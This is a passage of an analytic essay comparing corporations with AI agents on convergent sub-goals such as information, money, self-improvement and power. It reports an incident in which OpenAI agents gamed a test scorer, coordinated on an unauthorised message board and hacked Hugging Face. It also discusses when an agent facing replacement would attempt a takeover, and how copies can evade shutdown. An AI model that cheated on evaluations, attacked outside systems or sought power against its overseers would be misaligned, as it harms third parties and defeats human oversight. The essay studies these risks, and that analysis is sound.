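When the model had to pick a main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough, because the investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully and because records of earlier attempts could contain clues about the scorer as well as solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the analysis, was also one of the models that took part in the attack, and it tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting.

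The agents' actions are better evidence. They already had a way to produce the answers, so they had little reason to break into another company to steal them. The agent that had organised much of the cheating also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the test. We would expect this from an agent that wanted information only as a means. The general decline in activity at about the same time is less informative, because many agents had stopped running.

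We can therefore be fairly confident about what most of the agents were looking for, but much less confident about why. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. They also couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether it behaved differently in other circumstances.

### A sub-goal or a trained habit

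OpenAI itself attributes much of what went wrong to training. According to *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026), the company found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. The programmer Simon Willison had already suspected that training on scores was the key to the problem, after learning that the trouble began during a training run in May (Willison, 2026).

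Information could still be a sub-goal under this explanation, because training can produce agents that plan. Training on scores could make an agent want a high score, and the agent could then study the scorer to get one. But training may have rewarded the studying itself. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and if looking for clues about scorers had often raised their scores, they could have learned to do it out of habit.

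The agents' behavior on impossible tasks is some evidence of planning. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its tasks could not be completed in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these. Looking for information takes useful working time away from a solvable task, but an agent with an impossible task loses nothing by looking, so even a 1% chance of finding something useful is reason enough. However, the searching might also be a habit that appears only after repeated failure. According to a passage of OpenAI's report quoted in Reece (2026), the agents rarely "gave up" even when a task appeared impossible, and some took greater risks as they reasoned more about it.

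Planning and habit should lead to different behavior once an agent has submitted its answer. A planner that cares only about its own score has no use for information about the scorer after that, just as the toymaker has no use for a survey once its game has failed. Yet some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after they themselves had submitted their answers and stopped running. This wasn't just habit either, since several wrote that the information wouldn't help them but would help their peers. Other agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks.

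In this respect the agents were unlike the watch company, which keeps its records from rivals. They were also unlike firms that let others pay for lobbying. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. The agents may have cared about each other's scores, or they may have been following a trained tendency to cooperate. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. Many also believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose by being generous.

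This makes it likely that the agents sought information as a means to another goal, but it is weak evidence that the sub-goal is convergent. The agents all had the same kind of task, and about 95% of those in the attack ran on the same model, so they amount to little more than one example, like firms that copy each other. Information about ExploitGym's scorer is useful for the particular goal of passing ExploitGym, much as children's opinions are useful to a toymaker.

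A broader version of the sub-goal would be to understand one's evaluators. If a developer uses tests to decide which models to retrain or release, a model with almost any lasting goal has a reason to learn how the tests work. But the agents' reasoning was nearly always about getting past the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to deceive people.

The incident also shows how little weight the agents gave to anything other than getting the information. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. European firms cut back on data when the law made it more expensive, whereas these agents had no fines to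 pay and no customers to lose. Knowing that the attack was wrong did not deter most of them.

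## Differences in ability between firms and AI agents

To attack Hugging Face with 700 hackers, a firm would first have to find them, hire them and persuade them all to keep quiet, whereas OpenAI's agents needed only a message board. Such a difference in ability need not reflect a difference in goals, just as a bank with excellent lawyers doesn't want money more than a bank with bad ones.

But ability can determine which sub-goals are worth pursuing. A shop might earn slightly more if it checked all its rivals' prices every morning, but not enough to justify paying someone to do it. An AI agent would gain the same amount, but if it can check the prices in a minute for a few pence, it will probably do so, even if it cares no more about money than the shop does.

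"Corporations vs. superintelligences", an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists many differences in ability between corporations and an imaginary superintelligent machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, discusses many of the same differences in his talk. The Arbital list also includes a difference in goals: the machine's goal really is to turn everyone into paperclips. This is true of the imaginary machine by definition, so it isn't evidence about real AI agents. The differences in ability are easier to check, because real AI agents now exist.

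### Work that can be shared out

Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because some can work on the wings while others work on the controls. The Arbital article accepts that corporations are superhuman at tasks like this. Other tasks are harder to divide among people. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against tens of thousands of people, who voted on their moves over the internet.

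AISafety.info, a website that answers introductory questions about AI risk, makes the same point using Bostrom's categories of superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the "collective" kind, which gets its power from having many members. A corporation can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

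A larger workforce mostly increases a firm's ability to reach its sub-goals, not its motivation to pursue them. A café with three employees needs revenue as much as a chain with 30,000 does.

### Throughput and delay

Miles explains speed by comparing two ways to send a large file. A dial-up connection delivers the first part almost at once, but the rest arrives very slowly. A disk in the post takes days, and then everything arrives together. Throughput is the amount that gets through in a given time, and latency is how long any one thing takes. Miles thinks a corporation is like the disk because it can get through an enormous amount of work but can't do a single step faster than the people in it.

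Suppose a project would take one person 100 days. Several people could split 80 days of the work, but the other 20 days consist of steps that each depend on the one before.

| Who does the project | Days needed |
|---|---|
| One person | 100 |
| 80 people | 21 |
| 8,000 people | About 20 |
| One agent at ten times human speed | 10 |
| Ten such agents | 2.8 |

Employees need at least 20 days to finish the task, however many work on it, so a regulator who needs two weeks to react can still stop them. Ten fast agents would finish before the regulator reacted. Miles thinks corporations' slowness is a large part of why governments can control them.

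Speed doesn't give an agent a new reason to want money or survival. It might even weaken its desire for influence, since an agent that can finish what it is doing before its overseers react gains less by winning them over.

AI systems already respond much faster than people on short pieces of work, as the debaters in the British persuasion experiments found. Their speed also shows in how much they can do without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working this way, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass seven minutes on this measure by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the test.

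AI agents already read, write and solve short problems at superhuman speed, but whether they can carry out whole projects in the world that quickly is still mostly a matter of forecast. An agent that thinks a hundred times faster than its customer still has to wait for a delivery, a court date or the end of an experiment.

### The best of a thousand ideas

A firm that can't divide a problem can still ask everyone for a solution and use the best one. Miles made a simple model of this. Each person's idea has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. With $n$ people, the best idea has an average quality of

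$$100+20\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

| People | Miles's spoken figure | Average best idea | Average idea chosen by a poor judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 107 | 111 | 106 |
| 100 | About 125 | 150 | 125 |
| 1,000 | About 135 | 165 | 132 |

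The figures Miles gives in the talk are too low for the distribution he describes and would fit a standard deviation about half as large. His conclusion still holds with the corrected figures, in which the first hundred people raise the quality of the best idea by 50 points and the next nine hundred raise it by only 15. Miles leaves viewers to work out the result for seven billion people, which is about 228.

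The last column covers Miles's other point, that a firm can use only the ideas its decision-makers recognise as good. In that column, the judge's ratings have an assumed correlation of 0.5 with true quality, which halves the gain from asking more people. Miles's example is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pretty much the one that won the game. If someone in a Go-playing corporation had suggested it, the experts in charge would almost certainly have rejected it.

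Miles also admits that his model overestimates firms because people's ideas overlap. If any two people's ideas have a correlation of 0.5, the best of a thousand averages 146 instead of 165. Overlap could be a bigger problem for copies of one AI model because they had the same training. If the correlation between copies were 0.9, the best of a thousand ideas would average only about 120. A firm that wants new ideas might do better with a hundred varied people than with a thousand copies of a model that is no cleverer than they are.

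AI agents also need to recognise good ideas, and in 2026 they were not reliably better at this than people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of skills useful for AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AlphaGo could learn from millions of games because a program can check who won, but nobody can write a similar program to check whether a research proposal is worthwhile.

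Judgment also affects whether an agent pursues a sub-goal at all, because the agent has to notice that the sub-goal would help. The Arbital article suggests that firms may not be good at this, since a corporation is usually worse at strategy than its cleverest employee and often seems worse than its own chief executive. If so, firms probably pursue fewer convergent sub-goals than a really good strategist would.

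### Copies that have to work together

A growing firm has to recruit people, train them and give them a reason to stay. The paperclip machine in the Arbital article can instead run more copies of itself whenever it gets more computing power, and the copies cooperate perfectly.

Being able to copy itself gives an AI agent a stronger reason to want money and computer chips. A firm with an extra million dollars may need a year to hire and train useful staff, whereas an AI agent could use the money to run trained copies of itself the same afternoon. Copying also gives the agent less reason to protect any single copy, at least if the copies share a goal.

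Running many agents at once is now routine. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

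Perfect cooperation is much further off. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tests whether a team of agents can match one agent working alone. Teams of two performed 15% to 49% worse than the single agent, and on the harder tasks teams of fifty performed 80% to 100% worse. The agents collected the information they needed but failed to combine it.

Other tests have found similar problems:

- In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two copies of an older Chinese model answered 61% of a set of algebra questions correctly. Four copies answered 73%, but eight answered only 65%.
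- *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) looks at cases where helping costs an agent nothing. When the number of agents doubled to twenty, the efficiency of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 95% to 30%. Total output usually still rose.
- Language models earned only about 6% of the available score in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), on easy and hard versions alike, and larger models weren't consistently better.

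Groups of AI agents fail for reasons that are also common in human committees. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a study of seven systems that divide work among agents, in which the gain over a single agent was often minimal. About 42% of the failures came from poor design, such as unclear roles, and about 37% from agents that made conflicting assumptions or didn't share information.

Some of these teams consisted of copies of one model, so shared training isn't enough for good coordination. Two copies may have the same goal and still get in each other's way if they have read different documents. But many of the models were old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves well enough to do real damage. Agents already cooperate in useful but clumsy ways, while perfect cooperation between copies is still a forecast, and a rather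 doubtful one for the near future.

Better coordination mostly helps an agent achieve a sub-goal, but it can also affect whether a group pursues one. The 50 firms, for example, would have lobbied if they could have shared the cost.

### Better minds

According to the Arbital article, corporations show little interest in improving how they think. Very few even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. A corporation can train its managers but can't redesign their brains, whereas an AI agent might be able to improve its own algorithms and then use its better mind to find further improvements.

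Better thinking is on Bostrom's list of sub-goals because it helps with almost any goal. An AI agent that could improve its thinking more than a firm could with the same effort would have more reason to do so. It would also have more use for money and computing power, since both could help it improve itself. It might hesitate if it thought that the improved version would have different goals.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On the simplest reading, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old pace without that help.

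These estimates are very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. In informal polls, employees thought the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, although the companies let it use their models. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster at Redwood Research, had predicted a much smaller speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential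 RSI in 2027*.

People still do the most important part of AI development. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the biggest contributions to training on its own. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, though one of them said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

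In an earlier experiment, METR measured what agents could do without that guidance. It set six models to work on a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models managed gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and that agents were better value than people only for budgets up to $3,300. Newer models would probably do better.

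METR observed Anthropic using AI to build better AI, but an agent that improves itself without human help remains a forecast. Miles assumed for simplicity that corporations don't use AI systems, because the comparison would otherwise become recursive. That assumption no longer fits the companies most relevant here. Claude now does some of the thinking at Anthropic, and Anthropic can improve Claude, so the company has partly escaped the limit described in the Arbital article. Anthropic wants Claude to be smarter, but the METR findings give no reason to think that Claude shares this goal.

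### Long plans

An agent that can work for only an hour has little use for savings that will not help it for a year. The length of the tasks an agent can manage therefore affects which sub-goals it has reason to pursue.

METR's best-known measure of this is the time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for a task that a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks.

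Time horizons are much shorter in ordinary work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam uses data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too optimistic about what agents can do, and that the gap is widening. He is right that the chart doesn't describe ordinary work. The trend in OpenAI's figures is harder to interpret, because researchers may give their agents more difficult jobs as the agents improve.

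The tasks also leave out much of what a strategist has to do. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of the original tasks involved other agents and very few punished mistakes. A company trying to win a market or change a law faces rivals who respond, and it may get only one chance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

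AI agents have now been observed finishing several-hour tasks, though their ability is uneven. The Arbital article expects a superintelligence to devise strategies beyond anything people have imagined. That is still a forecast, though AlphaGo shows that it is possible in a board game with fixed rules.

### A chance of absolute power

Superhuman skill at strategy would matter most to an agent that could use it to take control. Tarsney defines an agent's power by which outcomes it could bring about, and with what probability. If one option would leave an agent able to do everything another would, and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

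Few real choices are so simple, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With option A, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. With option B, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| Agent | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
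| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants protection against a disaster, and the second wants a better chance of the one thing it likes. No ranking of the two options by power predicts what both agents will do. Tarsney's proof about such rankings depends on a choice like this one.

The problem disappears when one option is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better, whatever it wants. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

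An agent may want absolute power and still find it too risky to pursue. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to the agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and carrying on as usual is worth $v$. An agent with no scruples about the attempt will make it only if its chance of success is greater than $v$. An agent that expects 0.7 from carrying on as usual therefore needs a chance of more than 70%, while one that expects only 0.05, perhaps because its developer is about to replace it with a model that has different goals, will make the attempt with a 6% chance of success.

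Almost no firm has ever had to choose whether to seize absolute power. An oil company faces competitors of its own size, governments with armies, and employees who would go to prison for their part in a coup and get little of the profit. Its chance of absolute power is practically zero, so its restraint is little evidence of how an agent with a good chance would behave. The East India Company comes closest to an exception. It began as a trading business, used its own army to conquer much of India, and governed there until 1858, though its power was confined to one region and Parliament supervised it to some extent. This is a single case, but it doesn't support the idea that firms hold back from conquest when it is possible and profitable.

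Whether any AI agent will have such a chance depends on whether AI agents become capable of superhuman strategy, self-improvement and coordination. If one agent gets far ahead of everyone else, most goals would give it a reason to seek control, unless it was already doing very well or was averse to taking power. Tarsney accepts that AI agents could have such an aversion. If there are instead many agents of similar ability, each will face rivals who can punish a failed attempt to take control, and the thesis will predict much less about them. Each agent would then be in roughly the position of a large company today, and companies' behaviour would be a much better guide to its own.

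## Whether the case for AI risk also condemns corporations

If corporations behave much as advanced AI agents would, and such agents would be catastrophic, then corporations should have been catastrophic too. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, raises this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She restates the standard argument that superhuman AI will probably bring disaster, with corporations in place of the AI systems. The result "does point at real issues with corporations", she writes, but few people think corporations are about to end civilisation. So either the argument is mistaken, or it leaves out something that makes AI different.

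### Putting "corporation" for "AI system"

In Grace's version, the standard argument has three premises:

1. Any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes such a system wants will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, they will probably take control of the future from people, either quickly or by slowly gathering power.

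She uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable person. Many corporations already fit that description, since they can do things no person could do alone, such as building an airliner.

She gives several reasons for the premises, and they fit corporations to different degrees.

| Reason in the AI version | Does it fit corporations? |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed systems are more valuable to the people who use them | Yes, since owners want a company that looks for profit without instructions |
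| Training may produce goal-directed systems by accident | No, though markets may select for the pursuit of profit |
| Inconsistent agents have a reason to become more consistent | Partly, but companies can live with contradictory goals for years |
| Nobody can specify a goal that is safe for a powerful system to pursue | Yes, since "maximise profit" makes no allowance for a polluted river |
| Training may give a system a different goal from the intended one | No, though managers may pursue goals of their own |
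| Greater intelligence brings greater power | Partly, since a company can do more than one person but much less than everyone else together |

Grace admits that a couple of parts of the argument don't apply to corporations, but she doesn't think it depends on them. She is right about the first premise. Companies pursue goals, at least in the loose sense that assuming they have goals helps us predict what they do, and it hardly matters that those goals didn't come from machine learning.

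The difference matters more for the second premise. Training might give an AI system a goal that no person has ever had, whereas a company's goals come from people, and it has to sell something that other people will pay for. Still, in the original AI version, Grace's example of a goal that is useful for a while and then deadly is "maximize company revenue". Someone who thinks an all-powerful AI system with this goal would be a disaster should think the same of an all-powerful company with the same goal. So if the argument goes wrong about companies, it is probably because they don't pursue revenue so single-mindedly or can't take control.

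Another possibility is that the argument is right about companies. It gives no date for the disaster, and large business corporations have been common for less than two centuries. Someone who believes corporations are slowly taking control will accept the conclusion that Grace treats as absurd. Her objection can persuade only people who think we have companies more or less under control.

### Three explanations for the missing disaster

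Grace expects critics to say that corporations are made up of people who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to pose the same risk. She doesn't deny any of this. But anyone who relies on one of these explanations has to add it to the argument about AI and show that AI systems will differ from corporations in that respect.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, based their reply on ability. They argued that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, or roughly one person in 4,000 worldwide. Hiring more would make its workforce harder to coordinate, and the new employees would only partly share its goals. Jenner and Treutlein expect AI systems to keep improving well past this point, because people will keep wanting them to do harder things. For example, winning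 an election with the help of an AI adviser becomes harder once the other party has one too.

This answers the objection, but only by making a much stronger assumption. The original argument was about systems a little more capable than one person, and corporations are a good counter-example to it. The repaired argument is about systems that can overpower everyone else put together. Everyone else will also have AI systems by then, so an AI agent would need a large lead over other AI agents as well as over people. One commenter on the exchange pointed out that the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and that a modern army could do it with fewer. Yet no soldier today can take over even a small city alone, because other people have modern weapons too.

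Incoherence is a less promising explanation. Companies with quarrelling departments still pursue revenue for decades, and tests have given mixed results on whether AI models become more coherent as they improve. Grace suspects that useful AI systems might be only loosely goal-directed. A system could behave "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable", planning and forecasting as a manager would, without looking for every means to that end. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways. If developers share this preference and can act on it, loose goal-directedness would protect us from both companies and AI. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as an unforeseen way to work on a test, so developers can't yet count on getting the behaviour they prefer.

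Another reply to Grace is that she chose the wrong organisations. If the most powerful AI systems are the ones to worry about, we should compare them with the most powerful human organisations, which are governments. Governments have built thousands of nuclear weapons and come close to using them by mistake. Some companies might have kept nuclear weapons too if governments had let them. Companies therefore have a better record partly because governments, which are stronger, were supervising them, and an AI agent more powerful than any government would have no such supervisor.

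The record of governments only partly supports the pessimists, since no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. But it weakens the explanation that human staff restrain organisations. Human officials collected the grain during China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, and tens of millions of people starved.

### What people inside a firm can prevent

A company can act only through people. An engineer whose manager tells her to falsify a safety test can refuse, resign or call the regulator. The manager also has reason to hesitate, because a court can punish him as well as the company. In 2015 an American judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, the former head of the Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years in prison. He had knowingly shipped products contaminated with salmonella, and health officials linked the resulting outbreak to nine deaths. The company was bankrupt by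 then, so a fine would have had little effect on it.

Large secrets are hard to keep if many people know them. Suppose $n$ employees know about a serious harm, and each has a probability $p$ of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is only 0.5%, the probability that at least one of a thousand employees will expose the company within the year is 99.3%. With twenty employees, it is 9.5%. Real employees don't decide independently, however, because they have the same employer, the same lawyers and often the same beliefs about whether the company is doing anything wrong.

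The tobacco industry shows how badly this restraint can fail. By 1953, researchers had published evidence that smoking causes cancer. The heads of the leading American tobacco companies met that December, and in January 1954 they told the public in a newspaper advertisement that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory. In 1994 the heads of seven companies swore to Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive, and prosecutors never charged any of them with perjury.

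Insiders did eventually speak. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that Brown & Williamson had hired, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, which reached the newspapers in 1994. DeNoble testified to Congress that year, and Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, went public in 1996. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. But the settlement came more than four decades after the advertisement. The US Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed over 20 million Americans since 1964, including people who breathed in other people's smoke.

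Several things made it easy for thousands of decent people to keep working in the tobacco industry. Cigarettes were legal, so someone else would take the job of any employee who resigned in protest. Hardly anyone's work felt like killing, because a farmer grew a crop, an accountant added up sales, and the deaths came decades later from a disease that non-smokers also get. Parnell's customers, by contrast, fell ill within days, and investigators could trace the bacteria to his factory.

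So people inside a firm are better at preventing harm that is quick, obvious and illegal than harm that is slow and lawful. A company that tried to seize control of a country would have to ask its staff to do the first kind of harm, and most of them would probably refuse. Their likely refusal is a good reason to think that human staff are part of why no company has tried, but it doesn't protect against a company that does enormous damage through ordinary work.

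### When a firm no longer needs its staff

Suppose a company replaces 990 of the 1,000 employees who know its secret with AI agents that never report anything. The chance that somebody tells the regulator within a year falls from 99.3% to 4.9%.

AI agents might report wrongdoing too. A developer could train a model to refuse to falsify safety tests, and then a thousand copies would refuse, where only a few of a thousand employees might have objected. But if one copy is willing to falsify a test, the other 999 probably are too. Replacing varied people with copies of one model can make restraint much more reliable or much less, depending on the choices of whoever trains and instructs the model. The Hugging Face attack is discouraging because hardly any of the agents refused to take part.

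Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from firms to whole societies. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people reasonably well.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because they need people's work and cooperation.
3. AI will do more and more of that work, because firms and governments that keep people in charge will lose ground to those that don't.
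4. Economies, governments and cultures will then have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them.
5. Each of these systems can weaken the others, as when companies use their profits to influence the law.
6. So humanity could lose control of its future permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of national income. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. To show what happens without this dependence, the paper uses the example of rentier states, whose governments are funded by something like oil revenue and have less need to listen to taxpayers. Even dictators have needed soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated weapons would remove that obstacle.

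The argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require any AI agent to want money or power. Firms and governments supply all the motives, and the AI systems may do exactly as their owners ask. A reader can therefore reject every prediction about the convergent sub-goals of AI agents and still accept the argument. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that teaching each system to obey its owner wouldn't prevent the outcome.

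People might grow richer, from shares or government payments, while having less and less say in what the economy is for. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

Companies have begun to link AI to smaller workforces. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) cites Amazon's chief executive, who said in June 2025 that AI would reduce the company's corporate workforce in the coming years, and Salesforce, which said that AI had reduced its need to hire engineers and customer-service staff. The paper acknowledges that such statements don't prove that AI is replacing workers one for one. They also don't show whether the remaining employees have less influence over what the company does.

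How quickly firms replace their staff with AI could matter as much as how many people they replace. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry in which firms can choose any mix of people and machines. Under some assumptions about how their abilities combine, each firm reduces its human share smoothly as AI improves. Under others, the industry splits into firms with only people and firms with only machines, and a small further improvement in AI can eliminate all the human-only firms at once. In the smooth case, a firm's remaining employees can still strike or report misconduct for as long as the firm needs them. In the sudden case, employees keep their influence over the human-only firms until those firms disappear, but they have none over the machine-only firms, and a strike would only help those competitors.

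In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) complains that every feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario makes things worse. He thinks accounts like theirs leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, and fight. They may even act on their expectations, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He proposes the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people bring about because they believe very advanced AI is coming, whether or not it arrives.

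Jedlička is right that the process is unlikely to go ahead without serious opposition. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop it, and argue that firms' growing influence over law and culture would make that hard. The disagreement is about timing, because a general strike is a powerful threat only while the economy depends on workers, so resistance has to succeed fairly early. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance but not to expect it to succeed, and an upheaval caused by fear of AI could itself do great harm.

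The claim that people would be permanently disempowered also needs a separate argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and stresses that depending on a system needn't lead to permanent disempowerment. We already depend completely on the companies that run power stations, but a government can replace their managers. It could replace an AI system that ran a power station only if somebody still knew how to run the station without it, or had another system to put in its place.

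### Liability, competition, audit and dissolution

Firms are restrained by self-interest as well as by their staff. Grace observes that even very bad people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest, though she expects this to work for a smaller range of goals as an agent becomes more capable. Some of the arrangements that give firms an interest in behaving tolerably might also work on AI agents.

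Liability works by taking something away. Suppose a harmful act would gain an agent $g$ and cause damage of $D$, and that courts catch and sue such an agent with probability $q$. If the agent has assets of $A$, it can't pay more than that, so a purely self-interested agent holds back only if

$$q\,\min(D,A)>g.$$

Suppose an act would earn a company \$30,000 but do \$10 million of damage, with a 50% chance of a lawsuit. A company with \$20 million would expect to lose \$5 million, so it won't act. A company with \$50,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only \$25,000 and it will act. An AI agent that owns nothing has nothing to lose, so victims have to sue its developer or user instead. This works well if the developer or user could have prevented the harm, but badly if they couldn't have foreseen it.

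Competition restrains a company that cheats its customers, because they can go elsewhere. It could restrain AI agents too, as long as customers can tell when an agent has cheated them and the alternative isn't another copy of the same model. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition also drives people out of firms, so more competition is not always better.

Auditing may work better on AI agents than on companies. Executives can agree on a fraud without writing anything down, whereas AI agents leave logs and often written reasoning. Investigators used these records to study the Hugging Face attack. The advantage lasts only as long as the agents report their reasoning honestly and the auditor is independent.

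A court can also close a company for good. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and within months the firm had stopped auditing public companies and its staff had gone to work for others. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Shutting down an AI model is easier to reverse, because its developer can store the model and start it again. A shutdown is also easier to evade, because anyone with another copy can run the model elsewhere, whereas Arthur Andersen could not have moved all its staff and clients to another country overnight.

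### Contracts with gaps

These restraints all assume that we can say what an agent did wrong. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare the difficulty of telling an AI system what to do with that of writing a contract. They give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for \$200. The agreement looks complete, but neither party meant that the buyer should pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

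A complete contract would specify what each party must do and would receive in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people don't think of every situation, describing the ones they do think of takes time, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on something it can't observe. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide once more is known.

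Developers have much the same trouble with reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour in training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect them by circling round targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable, and that developers should plan for them as contract lawyers do. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models, for which a complete contract would have to score every possible answer to every possible prompt.

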